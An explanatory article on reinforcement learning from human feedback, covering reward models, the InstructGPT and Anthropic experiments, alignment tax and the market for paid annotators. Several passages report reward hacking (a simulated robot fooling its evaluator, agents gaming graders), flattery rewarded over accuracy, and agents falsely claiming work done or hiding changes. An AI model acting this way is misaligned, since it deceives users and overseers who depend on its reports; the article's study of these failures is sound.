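# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: what it adds to chatbot quality, how far it depends on human annotators, and whether heavy use costs reliability

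## How human judgement enters the training of a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. Paid workers, known as annotators, labellers or raters, read two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that this second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT in 2022, and most leading chatbots since then have gone through some version of it. By the time annotators see a model's answers, it has already trained on a large share of the public internet, where it got most of its knowledge of the world.

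### From predicting text to answering people

That earlier phase is pretraining. A neural network processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues text and answers questions only by accident. In an example from Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then ran on into an executive order, a note about the calendar and a treaty on plant varieties. All of it looks like text from a web page, which is what pretraining optimises for.

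A more everyday prompt from the same book is "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." A base model might continue in the panicking person's voice or produce a whole forum thread of replies. Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts paired with good answers, many of them written by annotators, and train the model to imitate those answers, still using next-token prediction. After this training, the model responds to the prompt as a request.

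Imitating example answers has limits, though. Good examples are expensive, and as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, qualities like tone and politeness have no single correct answer that somebody could write out. Comparing answers is much easier than writing them. Few people could write the ideal reply to a stranger with stage fright, but most could say which of two replies is better.

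The fine-tuned model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Lambert's book gives two example answers to a user worried about a presentation. The first says the user will be fine and should run through the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The second acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful, then suggests doing one practice run, choosing a point or two for the audience to remember, and resting. If an annotator picks the second, warmer answer, the developer gets a record of the prompt, both answers and the choice, but usually not the reason for it. The annotator may have preferred the sympathy, the more specific advice or just the longer answer.

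Developers train a reward model on the preference data, which consists of many thousands of these records. They usually take a copy of a language model and replace the layer that outputs tokens with one that outputs a single number, the score. Training adjusts this copy until the answers that annotators chose tend to score higher than the answers they rejected. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding ten to every score would fit the annotators' choices equally well. The reward model is useful because it can score answers that no person has read.

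The next step is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy because it is a rule for choosing the next output, generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model toward one particular string of words, whereas reinforcement learning scores the answer as a whole and also gives the model a signal about what to avoid.

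In the presentation example, the model might have produced the brisk answer and the warm one about equally often before this stage. Afterwards, if training goes as planned, it mostly produces the warm kind, and it responds similarly to questions about a driving test or a job interview, even if no annotator ever compared answers about those. Training shifts the model's probabilities toward whatever features the reward model scores highly, rather than storing the winning answer. If the reward model has learned to favor length instead of kindness, training makes longer answers more likely.

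The reward model learned from a limited set of answers, so its scores become less trustworthy on text that looks very different. Developers therefore usually add a penalty that grows as the policy's output probabilities drift from their starting point. KL divergence is the standard measure of that drift. Developers can also repeat the process by gathering new comparisons of the improved model's answers, retraining the reward model, and continuing to train the policy. Some teams skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs, a technique known as direct preference optimisation. Both methods rely on the same human input, which is people's choices between answers.

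It matters whose judgement is used. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set the pattern for this sequence of stages with their InstructGPT model, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They said their procedure fitted the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own labellers and researchers, and did not claim to have captured human values in general.

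The method began with video games and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a reward predictor on the choices while an agent trained on the predictor's output. Other researchers had already trained agents on human ratings, as the paper acknowledges, but this work used deep neural networks and succeeded on much harder tasks. The method was attractive for goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down, such as a backflip, the example in OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their labellers picked the best of four passages, because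 people had struggled to rate single passages consistently. The team then trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on the resulting reward model, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The tasks were modest (continuing a story in a given style, summarising an article), but the work already included most of the method later used for chatbots.

### Rewards that need no human verdict

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and the score can come from any source. A program can score a maths answer by comparing it with a known answer, or score code by running tests on it. In *Tülu 3*, an openly documented training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It is the last stage of their recipe, after supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

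*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, describes the automatic check as removing both the subjectivity of human preferences and the cost of collecting them. People still have to choose the problems and write the reference answers or tests, but nobody has to judge each answer, and no reward model is needed to predict those judgements. There is no test suite for comforting a nervous speaker, so for prompts like that, developers still need a person, or another model standing in for one (AI feedback), to judge which answer is better.

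Agent training applies reinforcement learning to longer tasks. The model searches the web, edits files, runs programs and responds to the output, perhaps over hundreds of steps, and the reward may arrive only at the end, when the tests pass or a grading model approves the result. To judge one attempt properly, a person would have to read every step. Preference data from ordinary chats also doesn't necessarily cover this kind of work. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says that at the time of the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of the company's alignment training was chat-based RLHF without any tool use. Anthropic believes this was enough when people mostly chatted with the models, but not once the models acted as agents.

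Developers mostly keep secret how much of each kind of training goes into a current chatbot. Anthropic (2026) discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 "underwent substantial post-training" (all training after pretraining), aimed at matching the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to work across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Neither statement gives proportions, so an outsider who blames a particular chatbot's habits on heavy RLHF is making an inference. Measuring the effect requires training versions of a model that differ only in how much RLHF they receive, and outside researchers can generally do this only with open models.

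### What "quality" can mean

People call a chatbot good for at least four different reasons, and much of the confusion about RLHF comes from sliding between them.

Users may prefer its answers. For the presentation prompt, that preference is nearly the only basis for judging a reply, and it matters because a reply that a panicking person finds cold has failed.

Liu and colleagues give an example in which someone asks who the South African president is. One answer names Jacob Zuma. The other, which the rater preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and the user should check recent sources. The preferred answer is correct, but the record of the choice doesn't show whether the rater knew the fact or just liked the fuller, more careful-sounding answer, and a reward model trains only on that record. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in a remark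 quoted by Willison (2024) that the reward model supplies "a proxy objective of what looks good to humans", which is different from actually solving the problem. OpenAI described an early example in 2017, in which a simulated robot that should have been grasping objects instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the human evaluator to be grasping.

Average accuracy does not show how consistent an agent is. Two agents can each succeed on half of all attempts, but one always completes the same half of the tasks while the other succeeds or fails at random. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but cannot predict when the second will succeed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by running the same task several times and checking how far the outcomes agree. An agent that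 fails every time is perfectly consistent by this measure, so consistency is worth little unless the agent is also right.

Finally, a chatbot can be untruthful about its own work. This hardly came up when chatbots only answered questions, but it matters a great deal when they do jobs that the user can't easily inspect. Anthropic tests for behaviours such as claiming to have finished a task that isn't done, using a solution already on the computer without telling the user, and leaving hidden code changes out of a summary of the session. A chatbot's account can be misleading even when the work is correct. For example, an agent that copies an existing fix and presents it as its own gives the user working code but misleads them about what it can do.

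Here, a reliable chatbot is one that is consistently right, admits uncertainty and reports its own work truthfully. This definition leaves out preference because people can like a chatbot that they shouldn't rely on. Rabanser and colleagues define reliability differently. They leave out accuracy, and include robustness (whether a system still performs well when a request is rephrased or a tool breaks) and limits on the harm that failures do.

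A model can admit uncertainty by abstaining, which means answering "I don't know" instead of guessing, or by stating calibrated confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that won't abstain to a student taking an exam where a blank and a wrong answer both score zero, so a guess can only help. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A model that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if its confidence is low to match. A well-calibrated model can also be unhelpful. If it states 60% confidence on every question and gets 60% of them right, it is well calibrated, but the user can't tell from its confidence which answers to check.

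### Two claims about human feedback

A common claim is that human feedback is a main source of chatbot quality and that annotators limit that quality. The argument is that everything the reward model learns about good answers comes from annotators' choices. OpenAI wrote in 2017 that the algorithm's performance was "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition". If that still holds, more annotators, or more expert ones, should produce better chatbots, and a shortage of them should hold developers back.

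Pretraining may supply most of a chatbot's ability, with feedback merely bringing it out. Lambert's book develops a version of this view, although Lambert thinks it fits light post-training better than the compute-heavy reinforcement learning behind frontier models. Annotators may also no longer be the main limit on quality, now that models can do some of the judging and automatic checks can grade maths and code. This may vary with the kind of quality, since annotators could easily be the limit on tone while having little to do with whether a proof is right.

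The other claim is that heavy use of RLHF and agent training makes models more competitive but less reliable. *We need to RL less*, an online essay from August 2026, proposes that when developers train agents on tasks they can barely do, satisfying the grader crowds out the models' other good tendencies. The result is reward hacking, or scoring well in ways the designers didn't intend. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, uses the term "RLVR tax" for side effects such as models abstaining less often and becoming less well calibrated. The suspected mechanism in RLHF is different: annotators reward what pleases them, and flattery or a confident tone may please them more than an accurate answer does.

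For this second claim to be true, the training has to improve something that customers or leaderboards notice, reliability has to get worse, and the training has to be the cause. Any of these could hold without the others. Reliability could also improve in one way and worsen in another, if a model answers correctly more often but is less likely to express uncertainty when it lacks the answer. Even if training does reduce reliability, the cause could be badly built tasks, with tests that a model can pass by cheating, rather than the amount of reinforcement learning. The essay offers a hypothesis but no experiment. One commenter asked whether anyone had compared training on tasks that a model solves a quarter of the time with training on tasks it almost never solves. That comparison could start to separate these explanations.

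## How much human feedback improves a chatbot

The evidence that human feedback improves chatbots comes mainly from experiments that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published between 2020 and 2023. In most of them, developers trained one model with human feedback and another without it, gave both the same prompts, and asked people which answers they preferred.

### Summarising Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI chose to study summaries of Reddit posts, a narrow task where quality is hard to define but fairly easy to recognise. Reddit users often add a "TL;DR", a summary of a sentence or two, to a long post. The team fine-tuned language models to imitate these summaries, then collected about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries and used them to train the models further with RLHF. According to OpenAI's *learning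 to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors for the project and paid them by the hour rather than per summary.

The main measure was how often labellers preferred a model's summary to the poster's own. They preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) 61% of the time, and those of a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation 43% of the time. On this task, feedback improved summaries more than a tenfold increase in size did, and labellers preferred the small model's summaries more often than not to the human examples it had first learned from.

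Labellers also rated summaries from one to seven for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. The feedback-trained models scored higher on all four, especially coverage. The largest of them, with 6.7 billion parameters, got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, against 20% for an imitation model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit users. It also wrote good summaries of news articles, which it had never trained to summarise, so what it had learned was not limited to pleasing readers of Reddit posts.

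Some of the gain comes from length. The labellers tended to like longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the limit. When the team corrected for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate against the posters fell from 70% to 65%. Length also explained about a third of its lead over the imitation model.

A bigger problem is the choice of baseline. The imitation model learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free, many of them probably in a hurry, while the feedback model was optimised for what trained, paid labellers preferred. It would have been fairer to spend the same money on carefully written summaries and train the imitation model on those. Stiennon and colleagues did not do this because of the cost, since their own data had already taken thousands of hours of labelling. The improvement is real, but an unknown part of it may come from paying people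 to care about quality rather than from learning by comparison.

### InstructGPT and the model a hundred times its size

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to the full range of prompts that OpenAI's customers typed in. Nearly half of the prompts asked for a piece of writing, and most of the rest were questions, brainstorming, chat and rewriting. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts, and ranked sets of four to nine answers to about 33,000 prompts for the reward model. The researchers trained versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's base model, at three sizes.

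Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. GPT-3 does better if its prompt begins with a few examples of instructions and good answers, so two of the researchers each spent an hour competing to write the best such opening. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the winning opening.

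The best-known result is that labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of these models, includes an example in which GPT-3 is asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It responds with more requests of the same kind, to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang. A small model that answers the question will beat a large one that doesn't. The result shows how badly a raw base model serves someone who wants an answer, and how little extra training can fix that, but it doesn't show that the small model knows as much as the large one.

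Comparing InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model that had supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF gives a better measure of what RLHF itself adds. InstructGPT beat that model about 73% of the time. Even this figure combines the effect of RLHF with that of additional human work, because InstructGPT was trained on human rankings as well as example answers.

The labellers also answered yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it followed the instruction, respected explicit constraints and would suit a customer assistant. On that last question, most of the gain came from supervised training, before any reinforcement learning. Averaged over the three model sizes, GPT-3's answers were suitable 81% of the time, the supervised model's 88% and InstructGPT's 90%.

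### Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2

Anthropic's first large experiment, reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), left out the example answers. The team started from a 52-billion-parameter model that it had trained to behave as if a prompt full of helpful conversations always came first. Crowdworkers chatted with the model and picked one of two possible replies at each turn. When the team reviewed its workforce, roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data. The team largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant.

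The final dataset had about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For the harmlessness set, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply. The two goals conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained on one set did much worse than chance at predicting choices in the other. Training on both sets together mostly fixed this. A chatbot trained only to be helpful was much easier to talk into harmful answers than one trained for both, which was still very helpful.

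For about the last five weeks of data collection, Bai and colleagues retrained their models roughly weekly on new comparisons. Crowdworkers clearly preferred these models to ones trained once on a fixed dataset. They also preferred the model's replies about 57% of the time over those of professional writers hired to play the assistant. The team cautions against reading much into this second result, because nobody was trying to make the model fail and the conversations may not resemble real use.

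In a larger effort at Meta, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) collected over a million human comparisons for *Llama 2*, and their raters judged the largest Llama 2 chat model to be competitive with ChatGPT. The two models had different pretraining, so the result reflects the whole training process and shows little about how much RLHF contributed. The paper is better known for arguing that RLHF is the fundamental reason language models can write better than their own annotators. People can recognise good writing that they couldn't have produced, so training on their comparisons can make a model write better than any example they would have written for it.

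The earlier experiments fit this argument. The Reddit model's summaries beat the ones it had first learned to imitate, and Anthropic's model narrowly beat professionals. But none of the three teams trained an imitation model on the best examples the same money could buy, so the claim that RLHF in particular is responsible remains plausible but not demonstrated.

### What a win rate measures

The people behind these win rates were often the same people whose choices trained the reward model, or much like them, so the models may have learned the quirks of a few dozen contractors. To check, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group that had produced no training data and taken no screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first.

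That mostly resolves the worry about individual quirks, but the second group came from the same vendors and did the same paid task. They had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts wanted. The test also doesn't cover experts reading answers in their own field, or people who tire of a chatbot's manner after months of daily use.

A win rate also measures how often people prefer a model's answers, but not how much better those answers are. A model could win 73% of the time by being slightly clearer on most prompts, or by being much better on half of them and equal on the rest. Because a win rate depends on the opponent, InstructGPT's 85% and the Reddit model's 61% can't be compared directly.

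These limits aren't very damaging for tone, format and doing what the user asked, because quality in those areas is mostly a matter of what people prefer. The experiments are good evidence that RLHF produced large improvements there, but weaker evidence about accuracy. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

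### Truthfulness and standard tests

Accuracy needs its own measurements, and for InstructGPT they point in different directions.

One test covered tasks where the answer should draw only on material in the prompt, such as summarising a given text. OpenAI's announcement reports that, averaged over model sizes, 41% of GPT-3's answers contained invented information, compared with 8% for the supervised model and 17% for InstructGPT (the paper gives 21% for InstructGPT). OpenAI advertised that InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3, the base model. However, RLHF roughly doubled the rate relative to the supervised model, and labellers still preferred InstructGPT.

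The other test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. RLHF helped a great deal on this test. The largest supervised model was truthful 52% of the time, but only 27% of its answers were both truthful and informative, so many of its truthful answers gave no useful information. InstructGPT of the same size was truthful 71% of the time and both truthful and informative 69% of the time. When instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, it was truthful more often (82%) but informative less often (49%).

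Bai and colleagues also found that RLHF raised TruthfulQA scores for their larger models, and the gain increased with model size. Yet their reward models could make serious errors when an honest answer was unhelpful. In one comparison of two human-written answers, the first was an admission of not knowing how US presidential elections work, and the second was a fluent account with subtle errors. The reward model scored the second much higher.

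Ouyang and colleagues also ran standard tests of language ability. The table shows some of their scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, all out of 100. The TruthfulQA prompt included six sample questions with answers, while the prompts for the other four tests included no examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
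| TruthfulQA (truthful and informative) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD v2 (answering from a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about details in a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax. Most of the decline on DROP came with supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, while translation scores fell sharply only at the RLHF stage. OpenAI reduced the losses by continuing to train on some ordinary pretraining text alongside the reinforcement learning, and called the resulting model InstructGPT. It recovered most of the losses on SQuAD and translation and did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't work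 nearly as well. In experiments on the smallest model, even a hundred times the usual penalty did not reverse the losses.

Anthropic's results were more encouraging. RLHF lowered small models' average score on seven tests but raised that of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which measures factual knowledge. RLHF on ordinary conversation also improved models that Anthropic had already specialised for programming, presumably because they became better at following instructions. Size can't fully explain the difference, since OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model got worse on HellaSwag without the mixture, while Anthropic's much smaller ones improved. The tax seems to depend on the details of training, and developers can often reduce it.

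### Adding ability or bringing it out

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it said the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach through prompting. It reasoned that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, which left limited room to teach the model anything new.

InstructGPT's behaviour on tasks that were rare in its fine-tuning data supports this. Over 96% of that data was in English and very little of it involved code, yet the model could often follow an instruction in French or explain what a variable in a program was for. The simplest explanation is that it had already learned French and programming in pretraining, and fine-tuning taught it to use them to answer requests.

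*LIMA* (2023) took this idea much further. Its developers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reward model or preference data. They proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style to use with people. Judges preferred LIMA's answers to those of Alpaca 65B, which was trained on 52 times as many examples. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

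*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) presents a method that uses no fine-tuning. It puts a short set of instructions and a few fixed example answers before the user's question, then lets an untuned base model continue. With strong base models, the answers scored about as well as those of some fine-tuned and RLHF-trained versions. The researchers also compared the models token by token and found that base and tuned versions mostly predict the same next token. Where they differ, the token is often a matter of style, such as a transition or a safety warning.

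LIMA still generally lost to Claude and GPT-4, both trained with RLHF. When GPT-4 was the judge, it preferred LIMA's answers to its own 19% of the time, which is impressive for a model fine-tuned on a thousand examples. Google's Bard gave a better answer than LIMA 42% of the time, and LIMA tied or won the rest. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

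None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RLHF, because the base models also differed. LIMA's wins over DaVinci003 could reflect better pretraining, and its losses to GPT-4 worse pretraining. OpenAI's comparisons are cleaner because they keep the base model fixed. In those, a well-chosen prompt and supervised fine-tuning each closed only part of the gap with InstructGPT, which still won over 70% of the time against either.

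LIMA seems to be right that the kind of example matters more than the number. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting model 78% of the time. The academic tasks were largely classification and short answers, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Stiennon and colleagues tested an alternative to reinforcement learning in which the imitation model writes many summaries of a post and the reward model picks the best. This also improved the summaries, up to a point, without any further training of the model that wrote them. That model could therefore already write good summaries and feedback only helped to find them, so in that sense RLHF brings out an ability the model already has.

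Early methods can fairly be described as bringing out abilities the model already had, but that doesn't mean the gain was small. If a model writes an excellent summary one time in sixty, and training makes that its usual answer, a user who asks once will usually get an excellent summary. Repeating the cycle of comparison and training can improve answers further, because annotators then compare answers that the original model would almost never have produced. Anthropic retrained its models weekly in this way, and later rounds added many more high-scoring answers to the dataset.

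In *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert answers "Boooo" to the view that RLHF is just a cosmetic layer on the base model, and points to how far post-training has come. His objection is fair for post-training as a whole, but it less clearly supports human feedback, because much of the recent growth has been in other stages.

### The preference stage in open models since 2024

For several openly documented models, developers have released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage of training, so anyone can compare the model before and after each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists these checkpoints for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and for the Swiss model Apertus 1.5. The usual order is supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, though for Apertus, reinforcement learning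 came before the preference stage.

Preference training is still useful in these recipes. In *Tülu 3*, most of the average improvement after supervised fine-tuning came at the preference stage, and verifiable rewards then added smaller gains, mainly in maths and in following precise instructions. Earlier open models such as Tülu 2 and Zephyr, which had preference training but no verifiable rewards, did well on tests of chat quality but lagged in maths and on instructions that a program can check. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also reports notable improvements from the verifiable-reward stage in models of different sizes.

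Hardly any of this measures what annotators contribute, because in the newest of these recipes the preferences come from models. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses a technique called Delta Learning, which pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and treats the stronger model's answer as the preferred one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on about 200,000 such pairs, and the conversational model of the same size on about 260,000 pairs, including some that a GPT model had judged. Before that, the reasoning model had imitated about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, compared with LIMA's thousand examples.

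Human comparisons therefore contribute almost nothing directly to Olmo 3's preference stage. Human judgement still has an indirect influence, because the GPT models used as judges were themselves trained with RLHF. Leading commercial developers may rely on annotators much more, but they don't publish scores from before and after that part of their training. The best public measurement of what human comparisons add to a general assistant, with the base model held fixed, is still InstructGPT's 73% win rate over its supervised version, from 2022.

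## Who the annotators are and how preference data is bought and checked

Lambert writes in the RLHF Book that many smaller teams use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model because human comparisons are expensive and awkward to collect. As of 2026, nobody had released an open model along with all its human preference data and the method of collecting it. Commercial developers still buy human judgements on a large scale but say little about it. Outsiders know about it mostly from Lambert's account of the buyer's side and from annotators who have talked to reporters.

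### From a prompt to a recorded choice

Collecting preference data starts with prompts, which determine the situations the chatbot gets feedback on. Developers can take prompts from their customers (as OpenAI did for InstructGPT), ask annotators to write them, or generate them with a model. If a set contains thousands of coding questions and hardly any prompts about grief, the reward model will have little relevant training data for scoring replies to someone who writes about a death in the family. According to Lambert, writing prompts is now one of the main things developers pay people to do in post-training.

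It is unclear whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers. Someone who asks a leading question may favour the answer that agrees with them, while a stranger has less reason to. Lambert credits OpenAI co-founder John Schulman with inspiring this question. Using a stranger makes long conversations hard to collect, though, because the same annotator normally picks an answer and immediately writes the next message in response to it.

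The developer then samples two or more answers to each prompt, preferably from the model it is training. A few kinds of request need no annotator after this. For example, a developer can ask a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", ask again without that rule, and record the first poem as the better answer to the full request. Most requests don't come with a rule that a program can check.

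Annotators of purchased preference data work from written instructions that the buyer and supplier agree on beforehand. These can be long and cover many priorities and corner cases. An instruction to prefer accurate answers is not enough by itself, because the annotator also needs to know whether a curt, correct answer should rank above a friendly one with a small mistake.

Annotators see the conversation and the candidate answers on a rating screen, and usually rate how much better one answer is than the other. A common scale has five points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so annotators had to choose one answer. Developers then typically train the reward model only on which answer was preferred, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

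A preference also shows only that the annotator judged one answer better than the other. If both answers are wrong, the annotator picks the less wrong one, and the model can still learn something from that. The interface may also influence the choice, in ways that researchers haven't studied much. Lambert mentions that people can think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly.

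The last step is checking the annotators' work. Suppliers may give the same case to a second annotator or employ reviewers to read the submissions. The buyer can also train on the data and see whether the model improves.

### A six-week contract

Lambert describes a contract worth about $500,000, which is small for this industry. It runs for six weeks, with a delivery every week.

Contracts for preference data can be hard to get because suppliers can't organise enough people to meet demand. Suppliers therefore favour customers with large budgets or famous names. They often discount the first batches to attract new customers. Some suppliers have repeatedly failed to deliver what they agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Default contract terms often forbid buyers from openly releasing the data, which probably helps explain why so little of it is public.

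In the first weeks, annotators get used to the task and buyers discover what their instructions failed to cover. Buyers expect to discard a larger share of these early batches for poor quality than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

This only works if the buyer can train on each batch quickly enough to tell the supplier what to change. A team doing it for the first time may not have the training code and tests ready. In the last weeks, it is then still paying people to compare answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data is probably never used in a final model, and calls this "just the cost of doing business".

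Lambert doesn't say how many comparisons the half-million dollars buys, so the example gives no price per comparison. A team that discards a quarter of its data pays a third more than the contract price for each comparison it keeps.

Teams can't always wait until the model is ready, either. Buyers have to book maths and coding annotators weeks ahead, and suppliers schedule their workers much as AI companies schedule jobs on a computing cluster. A team that realises in week two that its next model would be better for collecting comparisons may not be able to move the remaining four weeks of work to the next month.

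### Why developers have to keep buying

Annotators compare two particular answers, but training soon changes how the model writes. Once it answers the nervous speaker warmly nearly every time, the old comparisons of warm and brisk answers do little to help the reward model choose between two warm ones. Some of the new answers may spend three paragraphs on sympathy before any advice. If the earlier model never did this, no annotator has marked it down, and the reward model may well score it highly. The developer needs new comparisons to find out whether annotators would too.

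Researchers call data "on-policy" when it comes from the model in training or, more loosely, from a closely related model. Lambert counts 14 stages in Meta's data collection for Llama 2. Meta gathered over a million comparisons, so each stage averaged more than 70,000, more than OpenAI's whole dataset of comparisons between Reddit summaries.

The published evidence for this practice is fairly thin. Lambert cites research that found on-policy data particularly important for RLHF, but also says the need for it is "not well documented". Part of the case is that Anthropic and Meta reported useful results from repeated rounds. Olmo 3 doesn't fit a strict version of the rule, because its preference pairs came from two other models. Fresh comparisons are probably most valuable when the developer wants to correct the current model's tendencies, and less valuable when one answer in each pair comes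 from a clearly stronger model.

Example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't go out of date in the same way, which makes buying them less urgent. The model imitates them directly, usually starting from the base model, so it matters much less what the previous chatbot would have written.

### From crowdworkers to paid specialists

The early experiments relied on small groups of generalists, who could judge whether a reply was clear or polite. They would have had more trouble choosing between two confident, well-written answers about a drug interaction. As chatbots improved, more of their remaining mistakes were hard to spot without specialist knowledge.

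Developers therefore began paying for expertise. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. Mercor, one of the largest, began in 2023 as a recruiting tool and now supplies lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers who hold doctorates. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

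Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, according to figures that the technology news outlet The Information obtained in July and 茄子 (2026) reported in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that develop AI models, and about two-thirds went to the contractors. By June, revenue was running at more than $2 billion a year, according to a post by chief executive Brendan Foody cited in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). The $750 million funding round in November valued Mercor at $20 billion, twice its valuation 13 months earlier.

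Handshake spent more than a decade helping students find jobs before it started selling training data. Its chief executive, Garrett Lord, said in August 2026 that the new business had grown from nothing to about $1 billion in revenue in little more than a year, according to 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026). The recruiting business brings in just over $200 million a year. Handshake pays 60% to 70% of its AI revenue to experts and keeps roughly $300 million to $400 million.

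The other two prominent companies are Scale AI, which grew by supplying companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and Surge AI, which concentrates on RLHF and expert preference data. Investors are also funding smaller competitors. For example, Snorkel AI raised $350 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

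*How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruiting company's guide, cites a TIME investigation for the estimate that each major developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on human-generated data.

None of these figures measures how much developers spend on preference data. "Human data" also includes example answers, evaluations, and the tasks and graders that experts write for agents. Handshake's chief executive attributes much of the current demand to agents. Spending on human comparisons could therefore be falling even as the suppliers' total revenue rises sharply.

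Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts. Two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million. At an average of $50 an hour, which is a guess, that would pay for about 8 million hours in six months, or the full-time work of about 8,000 people. Many more people than that probably worked part-time, but most of the five million can't have been doing much paid work for Mercor at any one time.

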